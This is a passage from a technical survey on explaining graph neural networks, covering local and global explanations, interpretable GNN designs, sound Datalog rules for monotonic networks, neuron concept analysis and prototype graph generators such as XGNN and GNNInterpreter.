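| Local, for a graph with a house and a grid | The house and the grid | No |
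| Local, for a three-motif graph: smallest subgraph with the same prediction | Any single node | No |
| Local, for a three-motif graph: smallest subgraph that guarantees the prediction | All three motifs | Yes |
| Maximising graph for the positive class | One pair, such as a house and a grid | No |
| Three prototype graphs for the positive class | All three pairs | No, and they suggest the opposite |
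| Rule without negated terms | "At least two" | No, and it is false |
| Rule with negated terms | "Exactly two" | Yes |

The local explanations in the table follow two definitions from *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues, 2025). A trivial explanation is the smallest subgraph that gets the same prediction as the whole graph. A prime implicant explanation is a subgraph that gets that prediction both on its own and when any of the rest of the graph is put back, and no smaller part of it does so. The paper proves that, under idealised conditions, the training objectives of several popular self-explaining networks favour trivial explanations.

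For a graph with a house and a grid, the two definitions agree on the house and the grid. Under either definition, an explanation can't refer to the wheel, because it can contain only parts of the graph, and this graph has no wheel.

For a three-motif graph, the definitions give different explanations. A single node contains no motif, so the network classifies it as negative, and it qualifies as a trivial explanation even though it is uninformative. It is not a prime implicant, because adding back the house and the grid but not the wheel would make the prediction positive. Only a subgraph containing all three motifs in full rules this out. Prime implicants are more informative here, but Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues show that they are intractable to find in general and can be very large.

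A Shapley value would also miss the exception. If a positive prediction counts as 1 and a negative prediction as 0, each motif in the three-motif graph adds 0 when it joins first, 1 when second and −1 when third. Its Shapley value, the average of these, is 0. All three motifs would therefore appear irrelevant, although removing any one of them would flip the prediction.

Some local explainers can mark evidence against a prediction. *Explaining Graph Neural Networks via Structure-aware Interaction Index* (2024) introduces one called MAGE and tests it on a GIN that distinguishes houses from grids. After the researchers inserted a five-node cycle into a grid graph, MAGE could highlight the cycle as evidence for "house". MAGE can only highlight structures that are in the graph, so it could not highlight a wheel in a graph with only a house and a grid.

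A counterfactual explanation can reveal the reversal if it starts from the right graph. In a three-motif graph, deleting one edge of the wheel makes the prediction positive. If the graph has only a house and a grid, the explainer would have to add a wheel, which a method that only deletes edges, such as CF-GNNExplainer, cannot do.

The maximising graph would show one pair of motifs, with no indication that two other pairs do just as well. The choice is even more arbitrary for the negative class, since a plain random graph, a lone house and a three-motif graph all qualify. When Azzolin, Longa and colleagues ran XGNN on their imperfect network, XGNN could not generate any negative graph with a confidence of at least 0.5. The network had classified every plain training graph correctly, so such graphs existed, but the generator failed to find one.

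Three prototype graphs do better, since they can show all three pairs. But a three-motif graph contains every one of those pairs, so a reader who judged it by its likeness to the prototypes would be especially confident, wrongly, that it was positive. A prototype of the negative class could correct this error, but there are five kinds of negative graph and only three prototypes. A method that chooses prototypes for coverage would probably leave out the three-motif graph, because it is the rarest kind.

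The rule does show the reversal if it includes the negated terms. Azzolin, Longa and colleagues omit these terms from their printed formulas for readability, and tell the reader to treat any motif missing from a clause as absent. Under that convention, (H ∧ G) means "a house and a grid but no wheel". Copying the formula without the convention changes its meaning from "exactly two" to "at least two".

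A reading of the parameters could show it too. Suppose the last layers of the perfect network receive n, the number of different motifs in the graph, and compute

$$\text{score} = \mathrm{ReLU}(n-1) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(n-2)$$

The score is 0 for no motifs, 0 for one, 1 for two and 0 for three. The weight of −2 creates the exception for three motifs by cancelling the score. To understand this, the reader must already know that n counts motifs, because the weights do not show it.

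The definition by Chen and colleagues yields no good explanation in this case. If the three pairs are equally common, a house appears in two thirds of the positive graphs, but the network classifies a house alone as negative. It classifies a house and a grid together as positive, but only a third of the positive graphs contain both.

### From many highlighted motifs to a claim about the class

People often use local explanations to reach a global conclusion. They see the same motif highlighted in one positive graph after another and conclude that the network uses it to recognise the class. Lu, Mills and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Level GNN Explanations via Rule-to-Graph Readout for Logit Reconstruction*, object that "local explanations explain predictions, not the predictor". Written out in full, the inference needs four premises:

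1. The explainer highlighted motif M in every positive graph.
2. In each of those graphs, the network's prediction really did depend on M.
3. M has the same effect whatever else a graph contains or lacks.
4. M is not equally common in negative graphs.

The conclusion is that the network uses M as evidence for the positive class. Each premise can fail.

Premise 3 fails when a class depends on the absence of a motif. In BAMultiShapes, adding a house to a graph with only a wheel makes it positive, but adding a house to a graph with a wheel and a grid makes it negative. More local explanations of the same kind may not reveal this. The perfect network and one that has learned "at least two" disagree only on graphs with all three motifs. On every other graph they have the same trivial explanations, which are the pair of motifs if the graph is positive and any single node if it is negative. On three-motif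 graphs, the "at least two" network still gives a pair of motifs and the perfect network still gives a single node, so collecting all the explanations for each class would not distinguish the two networks.

Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues prove the general point with a simpler case, in which one classifier accepts any graph that has an edge and the other accepts any graph in which every node has an edge. Any single edge is a trivial explanation for both classifiers when they both accept a graph, and any single node is when they both reject it. Pooling these explanations therefore doesn't distinguish the classifiers. For labels that depend only on the presence of a motif, however, they prove that a trivial explanation of a positive graph is also a prime implicant. This makes the inference much safer for a rule like "contains a nitro group" than for one with an exception.

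Premise 1 fails when different motifs can produce the same label. No motif occurs in every positive BAMultiShapes graph, so a search for one that is always highlighted would find nothing, although the network uses all three. Searching for motifs highlighted in most positive graphs would find all three but would not show that they work in pairs. *Factorized Explainer for Graph Neural Networks* (2023) argues that when any one of several motifs can produce a label, explainers like PGExplainer, which weight an edge using only the part of the graph around it, cannot recover those motifs accurately.

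The highlighting can also be incomplete. Azzolin, Longa and colleagues tried a version of BAMultiShapes with an additional class, and in about 20 graphs that contained two motifs, PGExplainer marked only the outer border of the grid. They attribute this to the explainer, but they were comparing its output with the planted motifs, so the network may instead have relied on the border. Highlighting a whole motif can mislead too. In the simpler Grid dataset, Longa and colleagues note that one square is enough to separate the classes, because the random part of the graph contains no squares.

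Motifs common to both classes cause two problems. First, premise 4 is too strict, because a house occurs in some negative graphs, either alone or with both other motifs, yet the perfect network uses it. Second, and more seriously, a motif may be highlighted in every positive graph but play no part in deciding the label. *GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain and How to Find Them* (Azzolin, Teso and colleagues, 2026) constructs such a case for self-explaining networks with the usual two modules, a selector and a predictor.

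In their example, a graph is positive if it has more blue nodes than red ones. Every graph also has one green node and one violet node, which are irrelevant to its class. The first module counts the red and blue nodes, then selects the violet node if blue nodes outnumber red ones and the green node if not. The second module predicts "positive" when it receives violet and "negative" when it receives green. The accuracy is perfect, and the explanation is violet for every positive graph and green for every negative one. A reader who saw only the explanations would conclude that violet nodes indicate the positive class, but every negative graph also has one. The first module uses the two colours only to pass its answer to the second, and swapping them in both modules would leave every prediction unchanged.

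Azzolin, Teso and colleagues prove that several existing designs can reach the best possible value of their training objective with explanations like these. They also found such explanations after ordinary training, with no attempt to produce misleading ones. On the red-and-blue task, the designs DIR and SMGNN were at least 98 per cent accurate, yet their example explanations highlighted green and violet nodes. The researchers had chosen settings that favoured very small explanations, and DIR could keep only 1 per cent of the nodes, so the result may not be typical. On a dataset of handwritten digits, another design, GSAT, correctly highlighted the digit.

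To detect the problem, the researchers keep the explanation, put back different portions of the rest of the graph, and check whether any of them changes the prediction. This is in effect a sampled version of the prime implicant condition. On the red-and-blue task, their test rejected 70 per cent of DIR's explanations and 87 per cent of SMGNN's, while a test based on Fidelity−, which keeps only the explanation, rejected 28 and 54 per cent. Their test can also reject a good explanation when a partly restored graph is too unlike the training data. They accept this risk because they would rather raise a false alarm than miss a misleading explanation.

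### From a global rule to one prediction

The reverse inference uses a true statement about the network to explain one prediction. This works well for the perfect BAMultiShapes network. A graph with a house, a grid and no wheel satisfies exactly one clause of the rule, and the network classifies it as positive for that reason. This explanation includes the absence of a wheel, which the local explanation left out. The rule also distinguishes a lone house, which has one motif too few, from a graph with all three motifs, which has one too many, whereas the trivial explanation would be a single node for both.

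A global explanation works less well if its rule is only mostly true. "Exactly two" matches 94 per cent of the training predictions of the network that Azzolin, Longa and colleagues trained. But that network also classified 15 per cent of the grid-only graphs as positive. The rule doesn't match the network's predictions for those graphs, so it cannot explain them, and readers can't tell from a high average which graphs are affected.

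Overlapping clauses are another difficulty. If a network has learned "at least two", a graph with all three motifs satisfies all three clauses. The rule correctly predicts "positive" but does not single out one pair as the reason. No pair is necessary, because removing any one motif leaves two others.

A rule that is right about every graph in the dataset can still give the wrong reason if the network uses some other mechanism. In Grid-House, "it has a grid and a house" would be a false explanation if the network made its prediction by counting squares. One could test this by attaching five separate squares to a random graph with no grid or house. A positive prediction would suggest that the network counts squares, although such a graph is also unlike anything in the training data.

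Lu and colleagues' method, TreeX, applies global rules to single graphs. For a new graph, it lists which terms hold and which rules they activate. It then traces the motifs that are present to particular edges and reports the others as absent. The user can switch off one rule and see how the score for each class changes. These scores are TreeX's reconstruction of the GNN's scores, so the change explains the GNN's own prediction only if the reconstruction is accurate for that graph.

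Maximising graphs and prototype graphs are much less useful for explaining a single prediction. A maximising graph made of a house and a grid does not explain why a graph with a house and a wheel is positive. Showing that an input resembles a prototype graph doesn't explain the prediction either, unless the network compares its inputs with prototypes.

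## Global explanation by reading a model's structure and parameters

A trained GNN's architecture and weights determine how it makes every prediction, so in one sense they are a complete global explanation. They are useful as an explanation only if a person can say what each part does. Some GNNs make this possible because their designers restricted what the network can compute. With an ordinary GNN, researchers have to run experiments to find out what its parts respond to.

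### Linear networks

Simple graph convolution is a GNN with no nonlinear function between its rounds of message passing. The rounds then amount to repeated averaging, and a single weight matrix does the rest:

$$\hat{Y} = \mathrm{softmax}(S^k X W)$$

X is the table of node features. Multiplying by S replaces each node's features with an average over the node and its neighbours, and k is the number of rounds of averaging. W has a row for each feature and a column for each class, and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities.

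Suppose such a network sorts the papers in a citation network into machine learning and biology, after one round of plain averaging. Each paper has two features, which record whether its abstract contains the word "neuron" and whether it contains "protein". Training has produced these weights:

| Word | Weight for machine learning | Weight for biology |
|---|---|---|
| "neuron" | 3 | 1 |
| "protein" | 0 | 4 |

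For example, a paper that contains only "neuron" might have three neighbours, one with only "neuron", one with both words and one with neither. Three of these four papers contain "neuron" and one contains "protein", so the averages are 0.75 and 0.25. The score for machine learning is 3 × 0.75 = 2.25 and the score for biology is 0.75 + 4 × 0.25 = 1.75, so the network predicts machine learning.

The weights also give the rule for every other paper. Subtracting the biology score from the machine learning score leaves twice the "neuron" average minus four times the "protein" average. The network therefore predicts machine learning exactly when the number of papers containing "neuron", counting the paper itself and its neighbours, is more than twice the number containing "protein". This rule shows what would change the prediction, which a mask over the existing papers would not. One more neighbour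 with only "protein" would move the averages to 0.6 and 0.4 and change the prediction to biology.

Even these four numbers are easy to misread. The weight of "neuron" for biology is positive, but the word counts against biology because its weight for machine learning is larger. Adding 10 to both of a word's weights would change no prediction, so only the difference between them matters.

This clarity limits the network, because each feature has the same effect whatever the others are. The network cannot learn, for example, that "neuron" matters only when "protein" is absent. On BA-2Motifs, where all nodes have the same features, plain averaging would leave every node identical, so the network could learn nothing.

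### Additive networks

Bechler-Speicher, Globerson and Gilad-Bachrach (2024), in *The Intelligible and Effective Graph Neural Additive Networks*, allow curved effects but still keep the features apart. Their design, GNAN, has a small neural network $f_k$ for each feature k and another, ρ, for distance. For a whole graph, it computes

$$\text{score} = \sum_i \sum_j \frac{1}{n_{ij}}\; \rho\!\left(\frac{1}{1+d_{ij}}\right) \sum_k f_k(x_{jk})$$

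Here $d_{ij}$ is the number of edges on the shortest path between nodes i and j, and $n_{ij}$ is the number of nodes at that distance from i. A sigmoid turns the score into a probability. Each small network maps one number to another, so a person can plot it and ignore its weights.

For Mutagenicity, where the only features are 14 atom types, the model fits in one figure. The model consists of a curve for distance, one value per atom type and a constant of −5.6672. Calcium, sodium and lithium push the prediction towards "mutagenic", nitrogen and phosphorus push it slightly the other way, and distant atoms affect the prediction less than near ones. The formula applies the constant to every atom, not once per molecule.

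The same paper uses this model to explain single molecules. In one of them, a nitro group stands out as relatively important for the prediction "mutagenic", but the formula shows that the network has not learned to recognise nitro groups. It multiplies each atom's value by a factor that depends on the atom's position in the graph but not on which elements surround it, so a nitrogen bonded to two oxygens contributes exactly as much as a nitrogen bonded to two hydrogens in the same position. Without this global explanation, a reader could easily take the local one as evidence that the network recognises nitro groups.

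The figure grows with the number of features. On PubMed, a citation network of papers about three types of diabetes, GNAN learns a separate curve for each of 500 words in each class, 1,500 in all. Bechler-Speicher and colleagues show the curves for nine of the words. The word "children" counts against type 1 diabetes, which they take to mean that papers on type 1 seldom mention children. But the curve only shows how the model uses the word alongside the other 499. If another word already identifies most papers on childhood diabetes, "children" could get a negative effect even if those papers use it often.

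GNAN was the best or second-best of seven models on nine of 13 tasks. On Mutagenicity it reached 72.2 per cent accuracy, against 73.1 for the best model, but on NCI1, another set of molecules, it was further behind, with 76.9 per cent against 80.5. Bechler-Speicher and colleagues note that even linear GNNs do well on many of these datasets, which suggests that the tasks need less complexity than people assumed. A readable model may therefore be enough for such tasks, but these results don't show how additive networks would do on harder problems.

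### Networks whose parameters are small graphs

GNAN cannot represent a nitro group, but a graph kernel network can store something like one directly. Its parameters include small graphs, called filters, and it classifies an input by how closely parts of the input resemble them. *Discovering robust biomarkers of psychiatric disorders from resting-state functional MRI* (2024) compares these filters to those of an image network, which people can view as pictures.

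The measure of resemblance is a graph kernel, a function that takes two graphs and returns a similarity score. The most common choice here is the random-walk kernel, which counts the walks that two graphs have in common:

$$K(G,H) = \sum_{p=0}^{P} s^{\top} A_{\times}^{\,p}\, s$$

The matrix $A_\times$ describes a product graph, whose nodes are pairs of one node from G and one from H. Two pairs are neighbours if their nodes are neighbours in both graphs, so a walk in the product graph is a walk in both G and H at once. The vector s holds the similarity of the two nodes in each pair.

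Suppose the filter H is a nitrogen joined to an oxygen, s is 1 for matching elements and 0 otherwise, and P is 1. In the four-atom fragment with the nitro group, three atoms match an atom in the filter and two bonds match its bond. The kernel counts each bond in both directions, so the score is 3 + 4 = 7. If hydrogens replace the two oxygens, only the nitrogen matches and the score is 1.

KerGNN applies this kernel to the neighbourhood of every node, combines the scores with the node's features, adds or averages the results over the graph, and passes them to an ordinary neural network for the final decision. It learns its filters by gradient descent, which requires fractional edges, so drawing a filter means choosing a cut-off for which edges to show. GKNN, from *Graph Kernel Neural Networks* (2021), keeps its filters as graphs in which each edge is either present or absent. It can also use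 kernels that have no gradient, but it has to search for good filters by changing them at random, which limits it to smaller problems.

The filters are easy to draw but harder to interpret. If all nodes have the same features, as in BA-2Motifs, the kernel multiplies the number of walks of each length in the input by the number of walks of that length in the filter. A ring of six nodes and a pair of separate triangles each have 6 × 2^p walks of length p, so the two filters would give identical scores on any input, even though they look completely different.

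Another obstacle is the final neural network, which can combine the filter scores in any way it likes. Proszewska and Siddharth (2026), in *AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs*, tried to remove it in XGKN, a revision of KerGNN with four changes:

- The kernel counts only the walks that start at the centre of a neighbourhood, which ties each score to one node.
- XGKN normalises the node features, so that scores from different filters are comparable.
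- It adds up x log x over the nodes, where x is a node's share of the response, instead of adding up the scores themselves.
- The final decision uses a single linear layer where possible.

XGKN was more accurate than KerGNN on all six datasets, though sometimes by less than the variation between runs, and its explanations agreed better with the planted motifs. The x log x step makes its linear layer harder to read than the citation example. The function x log x is zero both when a node has none of the response and when it has all of it, so a positive weight on a filter doesn't mean that a stronger match with the filter makes the class more likely.

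### Rules that provably hold

Some methods restrict a network's weights so that a computer can derive logical rules from the network and prove them correct, whereas a person who reads weights or filters has to judge what they imply. *Explainable GNN-Based Models over Knowledge Graphs* (Tena Cucala, Cuenca Grau and colleagues, 2022) does this for knowledge graphs, which store facts such as "Dostoevsky wrote *The Idiot*". The GNN predicts missing facts, and the rules are in Datalog, a language of if–then statements such as "if a user likes a book, recommend other books by the same author". A rule is sound for a network if, on every possible knowledge graph, the network predicts everything the rule implies.

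These networks obey three restrictions. No weight may be negative, though offsets may be. Each node takes the maximum of its neighbours' values instead of the sum. The activation and classification functions may never decrease as their input rises. These restrictions make the network monotonic, meaning that a new fact can add predictions but never remove one.

This makes it possible to check a rule for all graphs by running the network on just one. Suppose a network flags an atom when

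$$\text{is nitrogen} + \max_{\text{neighbours}}(\text{is oxygen}) \geq 2$$

and the proposed rule is that it flags any nitrogen bonded to an oxygen. The smallest graph that fits the rule is a nitrogen and an oxygen with a bond between them, and the network gives this nitrogen a score of 2. Any other graph that fits the rule contains the same pair plus further atoms and bonds, none of which can lower the score. The rule is therefore sound. If the network also subtracted 1 for a hydrogen neighbour, the two-atom graph would pass just as before, but a nitrogen bonded to both an oxygen and a hydrogen would score only 1. One negative weight is enough to make the test worthless as a proof.

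For each network of this kind, there is a finite set of rules that derives exactly the same facts as the network from any knowledge graph. This guarantee is much stronger than the agreement scores of rules that researchers fit to a network's outputs.

The restrictions limit which rules the network can learn. A monotonic network cannot learn exceptions. For example, it cannot learn the BAMultiShapes rule of "exactly two motifs", because adding a third motif could never turn a positive graph negative. The conditions on each entity in a rule must form a tree, which excludes most patterns with cycles. The network also cannot learn that a relation is transitive (if a is part of b and b is part of c, then a is part of c), because it only considers pairs of entities that already occur together in some fact.

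The last restriction limits how many missing facts the network finds. On one benchmark, 98.5 per cent of its predictions were correct, but it found only 32.7 per cent of the missing facts. Two systems that learn rules by other means found 25.6 and 40.5 per cent, so the network's result was not unusually low. When the researchers removed only facts about pairs that still occurred together elsewhere, the network found 74.0 per cent.

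A set of rules can also be too large for anyone to hold in mind. *Explainable GNN-Based Models over Knowledge Graphs* reports 22 rules with one or two conditions for one benchmark, but more than 90,000 for another. Each rule is provably right, and a single prediction still has a short proof.

### How far the guarantee extends

Most GNNs add up or average the values of a node's neighbours. Tena Cucala, Cuenca Grau and colleagues (2023) prove in *On the Correspondence Between Monotonic Max-Sum GNNs and Datalog* that a network that uses sums and has non-negative weights still has an equivalent set of rules, which a computer can work out from the network. These rules need conditions stating that two entities are different, because a sum distinguishes one oxygen neighbour from two and a maximum does not. *Preservation Theorems for Unravelling-Invariant Classes* (2026) shows that monotonic GNNs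 can express exactly those conditions built from statements of the form "at least n neighbours satisfy this", joined by "and" and "or", without "not".

Averaging over neighbours breaks the guarantee even when all weights are non-negative, because a new neighbour can dilute the contributions of the others. *Sound Logical Explanations for Mean Aggregation Graph Neural Networks* (Morris and Horrocks, 2025) shows that such a network can learn to detect when at least half of a node's neighbours have some property, which no formula of first-order logic can express. Its sound monotonic rules reduce to conditions on a node's own labels and on whether it has any neighbour of a given type. In the molecular example, the rule "flag a nitrogen bonded to an oxygen" could be sound only if the network also flagged a nitrogen bonded to anything, since enough other neighbours would dilute the oxygen's contribution.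 Checking these simple rules was still useful, because it exposed nonsensical ones in networks that did well on the test data.

In *Relational Graph Convolutional Networks Do Not Learn Sound Rules*, Morris, Tena Cucala and colleagues (2024) trained a popular type of GNN, with unrestricted weights, on several benchmarks. They had generated some of these from rules as simple as "if R holds between x and y, so does S". The networks were often almost perfectly accurate, but none had any sound Datalog rules. To prove this, they attached extra nodes to the graph that reach the output through a negative weight. Each one lowers the score a little, so enough of them will cancel any prediction.

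The networks may still have learned the rules well enough for practical use. A sound rule must hold on every possible graph, including one where an entity has thousands of irrelevant neighbours, and a rule that fails only on such graphs may hold on all the data anyone will ever use. But there is no proof that it does, so a user can only test it on examples.

A partial remedy is to check the signs of the weights for each output separately. If every path into an output passes only through non-negative weights, that output is monotonic regardless of the other weights, and the test for sound rules works for it. None of the ordinary networks had such an output. When Morris and colleagues set weights close to zero to exactly zero during training, some outputs became monotonic and had sound rules, but accuracy fell. *Logical Expressivity and Explanations for Monotonic GNNs with Scoring Functions*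 (Morris, Tena Cucala and Cuenca Grau, 2025) has since extended the non-negative approach to a more common way of predicting links, again with many sound rules and good accuracy.

### What single neurons respond to

Ordinary GNNs have weights of both signs and no built-in labels for their parts, but one can still observe when each part is active. In *Global Concept-Based Interpretability for Graph Neural Networks via Neuron Analysis*, Xuanyuan, Barbiero and colleagues (2022) try to describe each neuron with a concept, a condition that is true or false of a node. A neuron here is one position in the node embeddings, so it has a value at every node of every graph.

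GCneuron starts from simple concepts chosen by a person, such as "is carbon" or "is next to an oxygen". It combines them with "and", "or" and "not", and keeps the ten best candidates at each step. A candidate's score is the overlap between the nodes where the concept is true and the nodes where the neuron is active, multiplied by the share of the neuron's total activation that falls on the concept. If a neuron is active at ten atoms, the concept is true of eight, and six atoms are in both sets, the overlap is 6 out of 12, or 0.5. If those six atoms have 90 per cent of the activation, the score is 0.45.

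In a GIN trained on MUTAG, GCneuron found one neuron that responds to carbon rings, another that responds to nitro groups, and a third that responds to anything that belongs to neither. To explain a class, the method lists the neurons with positive weights for that class in the last layer, along with each neuron's concept and an example graph. This explanation names each concept separately, whereas viewers of a maximising graph like those XGNN generates have to guess which parts matter.

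The labels fit some networks much better than others. On a dataset of film collaborations, many neurons matched a concept perfectly. On MUTAG and a set of Reddit discussions, the most important neurons typically scored only about 0.5, so their concepts leave out much of what the neurons do. Longer training made the neurons harder to describe, even when it didn't improve accuracy. Two MUTAG networks, trained for 100 and 400 passes through the data, had the same test accuracy but clearly different scores.

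A correct label can also be of little help in understanding the decision. In the film network, one neuron is active for people with at most seven collaborators and favours "action". Another is active for people with at most five and favours "romance". A person with four collaborators activates both, and the labels alone aren't enough to tell which neuron will have more influence on the prediction.

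### Neurons in combination

Because information may lie in combinations of neurons, Veyrin-Forrer, Kamal and colleagues search for activation rules in *What Does My GNN Really Capture?*. Each rule is a set of neurons in one layer that tend to be active together at some node when the network predicts a particular class. With 20 neurons per layer, there are over a million possible sets. Their method, DISCERN, gives higher scores to sets whose joint activity is surprising given how often each neuron is active alone, and penalizes long sets and sets that are as common in the other class. After finding a rule, it treats that pattern as known so that the next rule will be different.

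A chemist can't interpret a list of active neurons, so DISCERN then builds a small graph that produces roughly the same activity. It adds one edge at a time, using the same kind of tree search as SubgraphX, and favours bonds that are common in real molecules. For one rule linked to mutagenicity, it produced part of an amino group. For another, one version of the search produced a hydrogen atom with two bonds, which is chemically impossible.

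To test the rules, the researchers used the nodes that activate a rule, and the edges that touch them, as a local explanation. Removing these nodes clearly damaged the prediction on a dataset of mutagenic and harmless molecules, where Fidelity+ was 0.58, compared with 0.18 for GNNExplainer, although the explanations were smaller. Fidelity−, where lower is better, was worse than GNNExplainer's, at 0.24 against 0.14 on the molecules and 0.77 against 0.04 on another dataset. Some of that gap comes from keeping less of the graph, but the researchers also conclude that one rule is often not enough to produce the prediction, so an explanation would need to combine several.

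### Full access without understanding

A person can inspect all of a network's parameters without understanding it, even if the network is small. DISCERN's test network for mutagenicity had three layers of 20 neurons. With 14 atom types as input, it had 14 × 20 + 20 × 20 + 20 × 20 = 1,080 weights before the final classifier, few enough to print on a couple of pages. A person who read all of them would still not know which molecules the network classifies as mutagenic. GNAN may well have more weights for the same task, but it is far easier to understand because each of its parts depends on a single feature or distance.

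Weights in an ordinary network are hard to read partly because no single weight has a fixed meaning. Doubling all the weights and the offset leading into a ReLU neuron and halving the weights leading out leaves every prediction the same. Xuanyuan and colleagues use a neuron's weight in the last layer as one measure of its importance, and this change would halve it. Their other measures, which include the neuron's activity, avoid the problem.

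Networks also spread the same information over several neurons. The MUTAG network had at least three that respond to nitro groups, each slightly differently. Deleting one of them may do little harm because the others remain, so Xuanyuan and colleagues found deletion to be a poor test of importance. Someone who deleted them one at a time could conclude that none of them mattered, even if the network depended on them as a group.

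Attention weights are the part of a model most easily mistaken for an explanation of its predictions. The weights on the messages that reach a node add up to 1, and according to *Graph Learning* (Xia, Peng and colleagues, 2025), they let a graph attention network focus on the most informative connections. But a weight only sets how much of a message gets through, and the effect also depends on the message. Suppose one neighbour has an attention weight of 0.9 and a message that would add 0.1 to the class score, while another has a weight of 0.1 and a message that would subtract 5. The first contributes 0.09 and the second −0.5, so the neighbour with the lower weight changes the score more. Real networks also compute several sets of attention weights in each round, and there is no single correct way to combine them.

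Proszewska and Siddharth compared attention with the ground truth on BA-2Motifs, scoring each explanation by the Jaccard overlap between its nodes and those of the planted motif. Attention scored 0.20, about the same as marking the entire graph would, since a motif has five nodes and the average graph has 25. A gradient-based explainer scored 0.26 on the same network but about 0.50 on a GIN, which has no attention. The comparison is not entirely even, because the attention network needed extra node features. If all nodes start with the same features, their messages are identical, and the attention weights make no difference to the weighted average. On MUTAG, attention scored 0.75, about the same as the other explainers.

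## Prototype graphs found after training

An example graph shows what a network assigns to a class more directly than the network's parameters do. A post-hoc prototype graph is a graph or subgraph that a separate method presents, after training, as representative of a class. The network doesn't use this graph to make predictions, whereas ProtGNN uses its prototypes to classify.

XGNN, GNNInterpreter and GIN-Graph generate a graph, searching for one that the network assigns to the class with the highest possible probability. PAGE and GnnXemplar instead search real data for subgraphs or nodes that are typical of what the network assigns to the class. DGPExplainer, which deals with graphs that change over time, uses both approaches.

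### XGNN: building a graph edge by edge

XGNN looks for the graph G that maximises P(f(G) = c), the probability that the trained network f gives to class c. Gradients can't adjust edges that are either present or absent, so Yuan, Tang and colleagues (2020), in *XGNN*, train a graph generator by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error in which a program learns to choose actions that earn a high reward. The set-up has four parts:

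- The state is the graph so far. For molecules it usually starts as a single carbon atom.
- An action adds one edge. The edge starts at a node in the graph and ends either at another of its nodes or at a new node, such as an oxygen atom.
- The policy, which chooses the action, is itself a GNN. It gives each possible starting node a probability, draws one, and then does the same for the end node.
- The reward scores the resulting graph.

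With p(G) for the probability of the target class, the reward at step t is

$$R_t = \Big(p(G_{t+1}) - \frac{1}{\ell}\Big) + \frac{\lambda_1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\Big(p(\text{rollout}_j) - \frac{1}{\ell}\Big) + \lambda_2 R_{\text{rules}}$$

With ℓ classes, the first term is positive when the network gives the target class a probability above 1/ℓ. In a rollout, the generator continues from the current graph until it reaches its size limit. XGNN runs m = 10 rollouts and averages the scores of the finished graphs. The last term penalises rule violations, such as giving an atom more bonds than its valency allows. If the total is negative, XGNN undoes the step.

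XGNN needs rollouts because a partial graph can score poorly even when it leads to a high-scoring one. For example, the small network gives the four-atom nitro fragment a probability of 0.73, but gives only 0.33 to the three-atom graph with one oxygen bonded to a carbon–nitrogen pair. When the generator adds that first oxygen, the first term is therefore 0.33 − 0.5 = −0.17. If every rollout then adds the second oxygen, the second term is 0.73 − 0.5 = 0.23 (with λ₁ set to 1). The total is 0.06, so XGNN keeps the bond. Without rollouts, it would have undone the step and could not have reached the nitro group one atom at a time.

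Yuan and colleagues first explained a GCN that distinguishes graphs with cycles, such as grids and wheels, from graphs without them, such as stars and trees. The GCN was 97.8 per cent accurate on its training data. Every graph that XGNN generated for "cyclic" contained a cycle, and none that it generated for "acyclic" did. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the network very likely detects cycles.

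The graphs XGNN generates don't quite show that the network learned to detect cycles. A connected graph has a cycle exactly when its nodes have an average degree of at least two. This network received each node's degree as its only feature and averaged over the nodes, so it may have learned only a threshold on the average degree. XGNN generates only connected graphs, so its output would look the same whether the network had learned cycles or the threshold. Testing the network on a triangle plus many separate pairs of connected nodes would distinguish the two, since that graph has a cycle but an average degree below two.

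On MUTAG, the graphs generated for "mutagenic" often contained carbon rings and nitro groups, and those for "non-mutagenic" often contained chlorine. However, when Yuan and colleagues started the generator from other atoms, it also produced graphs with chlorine that the network classified as mutagenic. They suggest that this is a limitation of the network, and that training with more emphasis on chlorine compounds might correct it. It is at least as likely that the network never classified graphs by chlorine, and that a handful of high-scoring graphs was too few to infer a rule from. Yuan and colleagues also warn that the graphs may not be real compounds, because valency was the only chemical rule they imposed.

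### GNNInterpreter: adjusting every edge at once

*GNNInterpreter* replaces trial and error with gradient ascent. It fixes a maximum number of nodes and keeps an adjustable probability for every possible edge and every possible node type. To make these adjustable by gradients, it uses the same relaxation as PGExplainer, in which each edge gets a random weight that is usually close to 0 or 1. The network runs on several such samples, and the probabilities shift towards whatever raises the objective:

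$$\max_G\; \phi_c(G) + \mu\, \cos\big(\psi(G),\, \bar{\psi}_c\big)$$

Here $\phi_c$ is the network's score for class c before softmax, ψ(G) is the graph's embedding, and $\bar{\psi}_c$ is the average embedding of the training graphs in the class. The cosine is 1 when the two vectors point the same way. Other terms limit the number of edges and favor a connected graph. At the end, GNNInterpreter samples an ordinary graph from the probabilities.

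The cosine term keeps the search near graphs that resemble those in the data, which XGNN does with hand-written rules. When the researchers removed the term for the mutagenic class of MUTAG, the generated graphs scored much higher but no longer contained a nitro group.

The main comparison with XGNN used a GCN trained on MUTAG. The table gives the average probability of the intended class over 1,000 graphs. The last row is for random graphs with about as many nodes as a typical molecule.

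| Source of the graphs | Mutagenic | Non-mutagenic | Training time per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGNN | 0.986 | 0.991 | 128 s |
| GNNInterpreter | 1.000 | 1.000 | 12 s |
| Random graphs | 0.068 | 0.932 | None |

GNNInterpreter is clearly faster, but the probabilities are little help in judging which explanation is better, since both methods are designed to maximise them. They are almost no help for the non-mutagenic class, because a random graph already gets 0.93. Non-mutagenic looks like the default class that Longa and colleagues describe, which a network predicts whenever there is no evidence for the other class. The graphs themselves are more informative. GNNInterpreter's graph for "mutagenic" contains five nitro groups, and its graph for "non-mutagenic" contains no oxygen.

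In the most convincing experiment in *GNNInterpreter*, a GCN had learned to recognise four coloured motifs with 99.6 per cent accuracy, but the prototype graph for one of them, a five-node motif called House-X, did not match the motif. The researchers compared the two and guessed that the network relied only on how many neighbours of other colours each node had. To test this, they drew eight false motifs that fit the same rule and attached each of them, and the true one, to the same 5,000 base graphs. The network classified 99.8 per cent of the graphs with the true motif as House-X, and 55 to 88 per cent of those with the false ones. A similar guess about another motif, four nodes all joined to each other, held for six of seven false versions.

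### GIN-Graph: high-scoring graphs that mean nothing

The cosine term doesn't always keep the search from producing meaningless graphs. *GIN-Graph* shows two for the harmless class, both with a cosine above 0.9. One joins almost every node to every other, and the other is close to a plain chain. *GIN-Graph* reports that invalid graphs with high probabilities tend to take one of these two forms. A limit on the number of edges removes the dense graphs but not the chains.

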